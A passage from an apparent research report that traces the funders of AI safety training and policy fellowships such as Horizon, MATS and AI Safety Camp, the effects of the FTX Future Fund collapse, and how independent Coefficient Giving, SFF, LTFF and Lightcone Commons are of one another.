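| ILINA Program | Neither | Nothing to compare with SFF's grants, and nearly half of their maximum is a pledge |
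| Talos Network | Neither | Only one grant |
| Training for Good's EU fellowship | Neither | Only one grant, which also covers operating costs |

### Horizon's income

Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces the main figures from Horizon's tax returns.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | $11,715,985 |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | $11,876,590 |
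| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | $19,945,170 |

Two grants add up to exactly Horizon's 2022 revenue. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures for general support, and Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, evidently an affiliate of Coefficient Giving.

Horizon's tax return provides a second check. To calculate its public support, Horizon subtracted $11,599,230 in contributions from large private donors, which equals the Good Ventures grant minus 2% of Horizon's total support. Horizon had also received the money, since it ended the year with $11.8 million in cash. Coefficient Giving and its affiliates supplied all of Horizon's funding, so they also funded all of the fellowship, however Horizon divided its costs.

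Horizon counted less than 3% of its 2022 support as public because Good Ventures funded Horizon directly rather than through a community foundation. By comparison, MATS counted 93% of its support as public in 2024.

Coefficient Giving set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. At the time, Horizon's founders were working as consultants to Coefficient Giving until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. Horizon's spending in 2022 was far too low to include a cohort's salaries, so at least some of the $3 million was probably separate from the $11.8 million. If so, an estimate based only on Horizon's tax returns would miss part of the first cohort's cost.

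#### After 2022

It is much less clear who has paid since. In 2024, Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable. Both charities run donor-advised funds, and together they supplied 83% of Horizon's revenue that year. Coefficient Giving used the National Philanthropic Trust to pay MATS in 2025, but many unrelated donors also use it. The stated purpose of the trust's grant to Horizon, "HEALTH", doesn't identify the donor either.

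Cause IQ also lists $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which doesn't fit with the other records. Horizon received only $3.9 million in contributions in 2023, and the other grants listed for 2024 leave less than $1.7 million of that year's revenue unexplained. At least one of the listed grants must be a duplicate or belong to another year.

Coefficient Giving supplied between 41% and 98% of Horizon's revenue from 2022 to 2024. The share is 41% if only its two grants from 2022 are counted. It is 98% if Coefficient Giving also supplied all the other revenue except about $0.6 million, which was mostly investment income and grants from three other foundations. SFF's table lists no grant to Horizon.

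Horizon could operate for some time without Coefficient Giving. It had spent $9.7 million in total by the end of 2024, less than Good Ventures gave it in 2022 alone, and its net assets at that point would cover 3.8 years of spending at the 2024 rate. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, advertises $113,000 a year plus $15,000 for health costs. Pay and health costs for the 2026 cohort of 35 would therefore total at most about $4.5 million if all were ordinary fellows who stayed for a full year.

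#### How much of it was for the fellowship?

On its 2022 return, Horizon listed 95% of its program spending under the fellowship ($170,734) and the rest under written content ($8,236). This split is a poor guide to later years because Horizon then had only two employees and was mostly screening applicants. Its work has also broadened. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, mentions the fellowship, workshops and policy career resources.

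In 2023, Horizon gave $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists and $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress. Cause IQ lists both as fellowship grants, but it isn't clear whether they paid for Horizon's own fellows or other fellows.

The fellowship's total funding, even if known exactly, would overstate spending on AI because Horizon also places biotechnology experts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* mentions one fellow who worked on space. Open Philanthropy classifies the first cohort under both biosecurity and AI.

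### The dispute over Horizon's funding

In October 2023, Politico reported that Coefficient Giving was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It said Coefficient Giving had "effectively created" the nonprofit Horizon. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI companies.

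A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government, so the critics mainly objected to the conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. He described the arrangement as the AI industry putting its own staff into Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the connection. Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, worried that Coefficient Giving's network would distract lawmakers from harms AI already causes.

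Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Coefficient Giving, said the organization had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. He also denied that its funders or grantees were motivated by financial gain.

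The claim about screening is a little harder to accept for the first cohort. In a document updated in August 2022, Coefficient Giving said the program would consider candidates who shared its interests in global catastrophic risks. But it also said candidates didn't need any particular worldview, and Horizon had removed the wording about shared interests from its website by the time of the article.

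The critics were largely right about who was paying. Zwetsloot said Horizon was now independent, but didn't answer when Politico asked how much of its funding still came from its first funder. Levine wouldn't say how much Coefficient Giving had spent on fellows since the initial $3 million. By then, Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million, more than Horizon had spent in total through the end of 2024.

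Both men pointed out that other groups fund congressional fellows, and named TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Horizon gave money to both groups in 2023, so they were less separate from Horizon than the men implied. However, the $150,000 it gave the association was probably a tiny part of the association's budget.

Stretton's description of the fellows as industry staff has weaker support. fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding opportunities, reports that Horizon takes no corporate or government money, and the known funders are all foundations or charities. The link to industry is indirect, through Moskovitz, who joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and told Politico he would put any returns back into philanthropy.

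The accusation of secrecy also became stronger as it spread. Much of the original report came from public web pages, including Horizon's list of its fellows and where they worked, yet Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune (*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*) that Coefficient Giving was "covertly wielding influence". Skaggs's complaint is more plausible, since a congressional office could know that Horizon was paying a fellow without knowing who funded Horizon.

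Coefficient Giving also funded some of the places where fellows worked. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before the center opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner. Coefficient Giving may have paid for both the salary of a fellow at either think tank and much of the research team around them, but a calculation based on Horizon's accounts would include only the salary.

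### GovAI, IAPS, ILINA and Talos

SFF has supported all four of these organizations, always with general support. The table separates guaranteed money from matching pledges (‡).

| Year of round | GovAI | IAPS | ILINA Program | Talos Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $861,000 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | $121,000 | $402,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | $183,000 | – | $123,000 |
| 2025 | $60,000 +$696,000‡ | $272,000 +$300,000‡ | $369,000 | – |
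| 2026 | $552,000 +$274,000‡ | $475,000 | $121,000 +$459,000‡ | – |
| **Guaranteed** | **$1,594,000** | **$1,332,000** | **$490,000** | **$123,000** |
| **Pledged** | **$970,000** | **$300,000** | **$459,000** | – |

**GovAI**, the Centre for the Governance of AI, does research and runs fellowships for people entering the field. Open Philanthropy lists two February 2025 grants to GovAI: $2,995,207 for general support and $441,613 for "AI Governance Field-building". Field-building often means training, so the smaller grant may have paid for fellowships, but its title is too vague to count it as fellowship funding.

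Across these two grants and SFF's from 2025 and 2026, Coefficient Giving's share of GovAI's recorded funding is 85% if SFF pays none of its pledges and 68% if it pays them in full. Both figures exclude private donors and any other grants from Coefficient Giving. GovAI could have unlocked all of SFF's 2025 pledge with a single new grant the size of Coefficient Giving's general support.

The **Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)** grew out of a team at the research charity Rethink Priorities, and the table lists the 2023 grant under that team's name. Rethink Priorities still received the money in 2025, but in 2026 it went to IAPS's own charity.

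Tallinn gave all the earlier money, but Moskovitz gave $465,000 of the $475,000 for 2026, and Tallinn gave the other $10,000. SFF's grants alone don't show how much of IAPS's budget either man pays for, and none of the grant money is reserved for the fellowship.

**The ILINA Program**, based in Nairobi, supports African researchers who work on AI governance and related risks. Its guaranteed money from SFF fell by two-thirds in 2026, but a matching pledge could still make its total grant larger than the year before. To collect the full $459,000 pledge, ILINA must raise between about $115,000 and $1.8 million from others, depending on its matching rate. The table lists no separate charity for ILINA, and BERI receives the money on its behalf.

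**Talos Network** trains people for careers in European AI policy. SFF granted it $123,000 in 2024, and much of that probably went to its fellowship, which is its best-known work. But this one grant doesn't show what share of the fellowship's funding came from SFF, even if Talos spent all of it on fellows.

### Training for Good's EU fellowship

Among the grants to these six organizations, only Coefficient Giving's grant to Training for Good has a fellowship in the title listed by the funder. The $461,069 grant also covers operating costs, so it contributed at most that amount to the fellowship. Setting a useful lower limit would require Training for Good's accounts, or a budget that separates fellows' stipends and placements from the cost of running the organization.

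### Do policy fellowships have different funders from technical programs?

Coefficient Giving was the only recorded funder of both Horizon and MATS in their first year. The main difference between them is that Horizon had almost six times MATS's net assets at the end of 2024, although some of Horizon's money may also have been restricted. If Coefficient Giving had stopped funding both then, MATS would have been in financial trouble much sooner.

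SFF has guaranteed GovAI and IAPS about as much as it has given MATS, roughly $1.4 million. SFF's money probably matters more to the two policy institutes, since it made up only about 1% of MATS's cash in 2025. But SFF's grants to the institutes also pay for research, so this doesn't show that SFF favors policy fellowships over technical ones.

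## What did the FTX Future Fund pay for, and what happened when it collapsed?

The FTX Future Fund gave fairly little to AI safety training. The only two AI safety programs it clearly supported were ML Safety Scholars, which it promised up to $490,000, and AI Safety Camp, which it awarded $290,000. These two amounts make up about 0.6% of the $132 million in grants and investments the fund had reported by mid-2022. The collapse still hurt AI Safety Camp badly, because the camp was afraid to spend money it already had.

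### The grants to training

The FTX Future Fund's mid-2022 update describes all the grants in this table except AI Safety Camp's.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | Nine weeks of machine learning and AI safety for up to 100 students |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Its directors and its physical camp |
| More than 20 university students | $3,000 to $20,000 each | Summer research and study, mostly in AI safety |
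| More than 30 people developing skills or changing careers | $1,450 to $175,000 each | Various, including AI safety and biosecurity |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million | Scholarships and a summer program for high school students |
| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1 million | Helping students plan careers working on global problems |
| Ray Amjad | $300,000 | An organization to find talented young students |

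The last three grants were for education in a broad sense, and the update doesn't describe any of them as AI safety training. Counting them as training raises its share of the fund's recorded total to 5.4%.

Grants to individuals add little to the share that went to training. Regrantors recommended 110 grants of less than $50,000, worth about $2 million in total. Even if all of them had paid for training, the share would be only about 7%. Some individual grants were larger, such as $175,000 for a law graduate to work on biosecurity, but there were probably too few of these to change the share much.

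The update gives totals by subject area but doesn't assign each grant to an area. The fund presumably counted ML Safety Scholars as AI. The Atlas Fellowship could fit under AI, "Effective Altruism" or "Empowering Exceptional People". The fund's staff picked only one AI grant, worth about $5 million, and this may have been Atlas. If so, a quarter of the fund's $20 million for AI went to a program for high school students.

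The update doesn't mention SERI MATS. It gives only examples of the fund's grants, so a small regrant to MATS could be missing, but all of MATS's recorded funding for 2022 came from Coefficient Giving and LTFF. The update lists about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helped pay for student groups and their organizers. That was general support for effective altruism, and it's unclear how much reached students interested in AI safety.

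### Money promised and money paid

The fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their open letter, in which they apologized for "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor."

The $132 million is therefore a poor estimate of what recipients received. It also isn't the total the fund promised, because in June the fund expected to make about $25 million in further grants soon, and it operated for almost five more months. The figure also includes investments, such as $10 million in the vaccine company HelixNano.

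Later summaries often mix these amounts up. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* says that the fund "distributed" the $132 million and that about $160 million in grants never reached recipients. The second figure looks more like the fund's total commitments, because the $132 million and the $25 million add up to $157 million. If so, the unpaid amount must have been smaller.

It is unclear how much the fund had paid out before the bankruptcy. The most complete record is probably a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations compiled by FTX's bankruptcy lawyers. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post about the findings of a court-appointed examiner, mentions the list. But the list covers donations from the whole FTX group, not just the Future Fund.

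### How a bankruptcy estate recovers grants

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property becomes an estate, which new managers and their lawyers run for the benefit of the people the company owes. According to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order* of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, all but one of the FTX companies in the case filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the last filed three days later.

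The estate can ask the court to cancel some payments that the company made before it failed, which is usually called a clawback. Under US law, this can apply to payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company was insolvent and didn't receive reasonable value in return. The recipient may have to repay the money even if it knew nothing about any fraud. Donations are vulnerable because the donor normally gets nothing in return. The Future Fund launched less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so all of its grants fell within the two-year period.

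The estate first has to find the payments, and it can ask the court for a subpoena that forces a recipient to hand over its records. It can then write to recipients and demand the money. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* discusses a way FTX's estate set up for recipients to return money voluntarily. The estate's lawyers worked from the largest donations down, and a second law firm helped with the smaller ones.

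If the recipient refuses, the estate can negotiate or sue. Small grants are often not worth a lawsuit, which gives their recipients some bargaining power. A settlement usually ends the dispute for good, so a charity that signs one may lose the right to claim any of the money back as a creditor. That right could have been valuable. Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024) reports that FTX expected to have between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion for its creditors, enough to repay its customers in full. But it isn't clear that a charity would have qualified as a creditor, since it hadn't given FTX anything in exchange for the grant.

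The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to sue. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, counted more than 30 lawsuits that the estate filed within a few days in November 2024, just before the deadline. Several were against nonprofits and political groups that had received hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that most recipients that the estate hasn't sued should now be safe. The main exception is recipients that signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while the two sides negotiate. A demand letter alone doesn't pause it. Recipients outside the United States may face longer deadlines. One commenter in New Zealand was still waiting for a six-year limit to pass, though he thought a lawsuit over his small grant was unlikely.

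### What happened to the money

The public records show different things for different recipients, and for most of them at least one of the three amounts is missing.

| Recipient | Announced | Paid | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Apparently most of it | Unknown |
| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million | Unknown | Unknown |
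| Center for AI Safety | Unknown | At least $6.5 million in 2022 | Unknown |
| BERI | Unknown | Unknown | All its FTX money |
| Effective Ventures (US) | About $14 million for one of its projects | $22.5 million in 2022 | Sought a settlement for all of the 2022 money |

AI Safety Camp set aside $255,000 in case the FTX estate demanded it back, according to its organizers in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*. That is 88% of the listed grant, so most of the grant had probably arrived. The organizers had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. Their operations coordinator left, and the other two carried on unpaid. The camp still had $99,000 from SFF, but it was reserved for stipends.

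The camp evidently no longer counted the $255,000 as available by the time of its 2025 appeal, but this doesn't prove that the estate got it. The camp could have spent the money or still been holding it. Recipients can also give the money away, as one person with a small FTX grant did, waiting until after the deadline and then donating the full amount to global health and poverty charities.

**The Center for AI Safety** ran ML Safety Scholars, but most of its FTX money must have been for other work. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, more than 13 times the maximum for the scholars program. The estate wanted records of the payments and any contracts, but this request doesn't show that the center returned anything. The program was planned for the summer, so the center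 had probably spent the program's budget before FTX collapsed.

BERI, which was MATS's fiscal sponsor at the time, is the clearest case of repayment by an organization involved in training. It announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. But BERI handled money for many projects, and nothing links its FTX money to MATS.

Effective Ventures was the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds. According to *Habryka's Quick takes*, its American branch asked the court to approve a settlement to repay all of the $22.5 million it had received in 2022. It would keep about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, which would have been harder for the estate to recover.

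It is unclear who paid for this settlement. A reply to Habryka said that Effective Ventures had already secured the money and wouldn't use new donations. Habryka guessed that the money came from Coefficient Giving. If he was right, some of Coefficient Giving's spending after the collapse went to FTX's creditors rather than to replacing programs' lost income.

Some organizations returned money partly for ethical reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does technical research, initially set its grant aside. ARC's *Funding from FTX* says this decision was easy because ARC had spent little of the grant and other donors were willing to fill the gap. ARC returned the grant in 2024, minus its legal and administrative costs. It thought the question was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants and had worse prospects of raising more. AI Safety Camp had worse fundraising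 prospects, and ML Safety Scholars had probably already spent its grant.

### Emergency funding from Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving invited applications from people and organizations affected by the collapse. They could apply if FTX hadn't paid them, if they wanted to set aside money they had received so they could return it, or if they had expected a regrant from an FTX grantee. Their work had to be in biosecurity, AI risk or building the part of the effective altruism community that focuses on the long-term future.

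The offer did not guarantee that lost grants would be replaced. Coefficient Giving judged applications by the same standard as its other grants in these areas, and was raising that standard at the time. It warned that it might reject a sizable fraction of the applications, though it would take the benefits of stability into account. When a commenter suggested insuring grantees against clawbacks, a staff member replied that Coefficient Giving didn't expect to offer this. Another commenter thought insurance could backfire, because the FTX estate would be more likely to sue a grantee with a wealthy backer.

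The only total for this effort is $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, an amount Open Philanthropy updated in March 2024. This is only part of the replacement funding, because Open Philanthropy lists the grants to organizations on other pages. It may also include people working on biosecurity or community building, so it isn't a total for AI safety training.

AI Safety Camp applied unsuccessfully in early 2023 for money to cover its FTX funds. Its organizers had heard of at least one other organization in the same position. Coefficient Giving may have thought the camp fell below its higher standard, though the organizers suspected other reasons for the rejection.

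### Did Coefficient Giving's share rise?

The collapse removed a large potential funder, but the records for training programs show little sign that Coefficient Giving took over FTX's share, partly because FTX had funded few of them. Between 2022 and 2023, Coefficient Giving's recorded share stayed at 100% for BlueDot and at zero for AI Safety Camp. The records for ARENA and Horizon don't allow a comparison.

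MATS has the best data, and Coefficient Giving's recorded share of MATS's funding fell from 94% in 2022 to 86% in 2023. The 2023 figure includes a grant to BERI for the fourth cohort. Open Philanthropy lists this grant as $428,942, far less than the $1.7 million expected based on the third cohort's grants.

However, calendar years are a bad way to divide the data, because $3.59 million of the 2022 awards date from November, the month of the collapse. Good Ventures lists that money under *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* and an entry for BERI. Dividing the awards at the start of November instead reverses the result.

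| Period | Coefficient Giving's awards for MATS | Other recorded grants | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2022 | $1,465,507 | $316,000 | 82% |
| November 2022 to December 2023 | $6,232,681 | $442,000 | 93% |

This rise is weak evidence that the collapse mattered. The lower share in the first period depends on a single grant from LTFF, and Coefficient Giving may have decided on the November awards before FTX failed. MATS also has no recorded FTX money, so the new awards weren't obviously replacing lost FTX funding.

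The Center for AI Safety is a more convincing example of one funder replacing another. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $9.2 million from Good Ventures in 2023, about 71% of the $13.0 million in grants on record for 2023 and 2024. It lists no grants from 2022, so it doesn't show Good Ventures' share before the collapse. The center also does research and advocacy, and the records don't show how much it spent on training.

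## Are the funders independent of one another and of effective altruism?

The funders are only partly independent of one another. Coefficient Giving and SFF have both given money to LTFF, and in 2026 SFF began recommending grants from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work. Several people have also chosen grants for more than one funder. Whether the funders are independent of effective altruism depends heavily on who counts as an effective altruist funder. Such funders supplied less than 1% of the grants on record for MATS by one reasonable test and about 97% by another.

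### Money that moves between funders

SFF recommended grants to LTFF of $675,000 and $1,417,000 in 2021 and $692,000 in 2023. Any program that LTFF funded soon afterwards probably received some of this money from SFF's donors, but the program's grant record would list only LTFF.

In a 2023 announcement, EA Funds said that Coefficient Giving had supplied a substantial part of LTFF's budget over the previous year and had paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, though most of LTFF's money had come from other donors. Coefficient Giving then replaced its fixed grant with a six-month matching offer of $2 for every $1 the public gave LTFF, up to $3.5 million. EA Funds expected about $120,000 a month in public donations, or $360,000 with the match. At that rate, Coefficient Giving would supply two-thirds of LTFF's income but give only $1.44 million of the $3.5 million over the six months.

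Coefficient Giving wouldn't match gifts from donors who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to related causes, because it didn't want LTFF to depend more on the field's existing major donors. This probably ruled out Tallinn, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $21 million in the first half of 2023 alone, and most of that was presumably his money.

Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran separate rounds in the second half of 2023, with different evaluators but similar applicants. Tallinn was the largest funder of both, according to SFF.

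### Moskovitz's grants through SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 115 recommendations for 2026 so far. Of these, 70 name both Tallinn and Moskovitz, and none names Moskovitz alone. Moskovitz's amounts total $29.0 million, and Tallinn's total $25.1 million plus up to $9.0 million in matching pledges. Moskovitz therefore supplied 54% of the guaranteed money, though many people would think of the round as Tallinn's.

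The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) seems to have planned the round without Moskovitz. When it invited applications, it named Tallinn as the only funder and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Tallinn's grants and pledges alone fall within that range, so Moskovitz's money was probably an addition.

It is unclear how Moskovitz chose his amounts, or whether any of the money passed through Coefficient Giving. SFF's table lists him rather than Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, which suggests a personal gift. He has made at least one other large donation under his own name, $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

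Moskovitz evidently didn't just copy Tallinn, since he supplied less than 1% of the guaranteed money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience but more than 99% for the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation. The two donors either disagreed about which projects were best or relied on different evaluators.

Some of his money also went to groups that Coefficient Giving had turned down or stopped funding. AI Safety Camp, for example, received $137,000 after Coefficient Giving had rejected it in 2023. His largest grant in the round, $3.0 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community. This is surprising because Moskovitz had criticized rationalist norms in comments on the EA Forum. He wrote there that he couldn't control the effective altruism community's norms, but could control whether he fueled them.

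An estimate of how much Moskovitz gives to AI safety training now has to include SFF's table as well as Coefficient Giving's database.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and is also one of LTFF's managers, launched the cost-sharing platform Lightcone Commons in 2026. Lightcone Commons gave this tentative list of funders for its first round:

| Funder | Planned amount | Share |
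|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | 41% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $5 million | 21% |
| Two anonymous donors | $5 million or more | 21% |
| LTFF | $2 million | 8% |
| AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund | $2 million | 8% |
| Two named individuals | $0.3 million | 1% |

Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on the platform finding $10 million from others. The other funders on the list, excluding Moskovitz, had planned to give only about $9.3 million, so if Moskovitz had withdrawn, the platform might have lost Tallinn's money too.

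If Tallinn, Moskovitz and LTFF all wanted to give a training program $170,000, then under the platform's proportional split Tallinn would pay $100,000, Moskovitz $50,000 and LTFF $20,000. A record that named only Lightcone Commons would not show any of the three funders, and even one that named them all would not show whose money LTFF was spending.

A commenter on the announcement saw a similar problem with matching pledges. He thought it would be strange for a grant from Coefficient Giving to count as the outside money needed for a match from Moskovitz. Habryka replied that he didn't expect many applicants to ask for matching.

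Lightcone Commons has since decided its first grants. Until the round ended, funders could change their amounts or withdraw, so the final split may differ from the one in the table.

### A shared investment

Moskovitz and Tallinn also own part of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Liron Shapira, who evaluated applications for SFF in 2026, describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders (Shapira 2026, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz and Tuna's stake at about $500 million, compared with a personal fortune of $11 billion and roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures. A fall in Anthropic's value would probably affect Tallinn's giving much more than theirs.

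Coefficient Giving may become more exposed to Anthropic as it takes on other donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls it a favorite of Anthropic's executives and reports that it is likely to handle much of the new money from AI fortunes. More donors would make it less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but many of the new donors could lose money at the same time.

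### Regrouping grants by original donor

Working out whose money a program received starts with its list of grants, after removing duplicates. Each grant from a single donor is listed under that donor's name. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants go under Moskovitz and Tuna, as do Good Ventures' grants. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. SFF's grants go under the name in the "source" column.

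Divide each grant from a pooled fund like LTFF among the fund's donors:

> Donor's part of the grant = the grant × (the donor's payments to the fund ÷ all the fund's income in the same period)

Then add up each donor's parts and direct grants. The program's total should stay the same.

One example is the $40,680 that LTFF listed for Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree in its report for May 2023 to March 2024. The best available figures for LTFF's income around then are EA Funds' forecast of $720,000 in donations over six months and the $1.44 million match. It isn't clear whether the forecast included SFF's $692,000, so the table shows the result both without that sum and with it added as a separate, unmatched payment.

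| Original donor | Without SFF's money | With SFF's money |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through Coefficient Giving | $27,120 (67%) | $20,540 (50%) |
| Tallinn, through SFF | – | $9,870 (24%) |
| Other donors | $13,560 (33%) | $10,270 (25%) |

The table assumes that Moskovitz and Tuna supplied the whole match and that Tallinn supplied all of SFF's grant. In either version, at least half of this LTFF grant originally came from Coefficient Giving.

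The method also assumes that each donor's share of LTFF's spending matched its share of LTFF's income. That is reasonable when donors set no restrictions and the fund spends money soon after it arrives. It works badly when the fund is spending an old balance, which LTFF may have been doing, since Coefficient Giving had given it a large grant in February 2022. The forecast could also have been wrong.

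Regrouping makes little difference for MATS. Even if half of LTFF's money had come from Coefficient Giving, Coefficient Giving's share of MATS's recorded 2022 funding would rise only from 94% to 97%. Regrouping matters much more for a person or small project whose only grant came from LTFF.

### People who choose grants for several funders

Two funders can also make the same mistakes if the same people advise both, even if they share no money. Until 2023 this was a serious concern for LTFF and Coefficient Giving. Asya Bergal became LTFF's chair in February 2021 and joined Coefficient Giving's staff two months later. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, was also on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised the head of EA Funds.

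Bergal held both jobs in June 2022, when LTFF gave MATS $316,000. Coefficient Giving had already awarded MATS $1.2 million. It is unclear how much she influenced LTFF's decision, but the two funders' support was weaker evidence of MATS's quality than two fully independent decisions would have been.

Coefficient Giving's influence didn't depend on instructions. EA Funds says some fund managers wanted to give Coefficient Giving's views more weight than its staff member responsible for the grant thought necessary.

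After the FTX Future Fund shut down, EA Funds and Coefficient Giving decided to separate. Bergal and the chair of another fund, who both worked at Coefficient Giving, agreed to step down as chairs. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Coefficient Giving again, and its head began meeting with a different board member. EA Funds hoped that small projects would rely less on one funder and that people would be more willing to disagree with Coefficient Giving. As a result of the separation, it expected to spend more time on fundraising and to reject some good applications for lack of money.

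The separation did not address LTFF's overlap with Tallinn's grantmaking, and that overlap has since grown. Habryka has worked on grants for SFF, LTFF, Lightspeed Grants and the ARM Fund. Caleb Parikh heads LTFF and directs the ARM Fund, which are both funders of Lightcone Commons. He also evaluates applications for the platform, which gives him a role in its recommendations.

SFF and Lightcone Commons also share evaluators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Nate Soares evaluated applications for SFF in 2025, and he now evaluates them for Lightcone Commons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Habryka would like to add Scott Alexander, another blogger, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists as an evaluator.

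Existing impressions of a program probably matter a lot in these rounds because evaluators have little time. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that SFF's last round had more than 200 applications and that evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on it, which is about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time. A program that made a poor impression on him in one round may have trouble changing his mind in the next, even if the next round is for a different funder.

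Lightcone Commons could make funders more or less independent. It has imported most of LTFF's pending applications, so more funders will see small projects. Nobody can veto a grant, and donors can bring their own evaluators. But evaluators can see one another's rankings by default, which may lead them to rank projects similarly.

Lightcone waived its fees on LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* argued that fees were a smaller issue than personal ties, because the field is so small that grantmakers will often be judging friends and former colleagues. He thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone acknowledged it.

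Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, but his grant to AI Safety Camp went through a different selection process, which reached a different decision about the camp from Coefficient Giving's. Shared money and shared judgment therefore need to be considered separately. If Moskovitz stopped giving altogether, however, both sources of funding would be at risk.

### Which funders are effective altruist?

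There are at least three criteria for deciding whether a funder is independent of effective altruism: whether it describes itself as effective altruist, whether it grew out of the movement, and whether its donors give effective altruist reasons for their grants.

**Coefficient Giving**'s description of itself is weak evidence that it belongs to effective altruism, since Forbes India reports that Tuna prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label." Its origins are strong evidence, because Semafor reports that its founders and many early employees were sympathetic to the movement. Its donors also mostly pass the third test. Forbes India traces their early interest in AI to their embrace of effective altruism, although someone could easily accept Tuna's own argument, that competition pushes AI companies forward too quickly without coordination between companies and countries, without being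 an effective altruist.

**SFF** grew out of Tallinn's giving and doesn't call itself effective altruist. Tallinn has funded effective altruist groups, but his stated reason for worrying about AI is much more ordinary. Shapira quotes him as saying that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk." His other grants are also hard to explain as effective altruism. SFF's 2026 list includes $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies and $250,000 for work on self-governing jurisdictions. Moskovitz's grants through SFF are different, because the reasons he and Tuna give for their funding mostly fit effective altruism.

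**LTFF** easily passes the first two tests, since it is part of EA Funds, which is named after effective altruism, and it began at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It also mostly passes the third because many of its donors were members of the community, though Tallinn's contributions are an exception.

The next table shows how much the answer changes. It leaves out matching pledges, and its first row uses the rough 2025 totals of $400 million for Coefficient Giving, $35 million for SFF and $3 million for LTFF.

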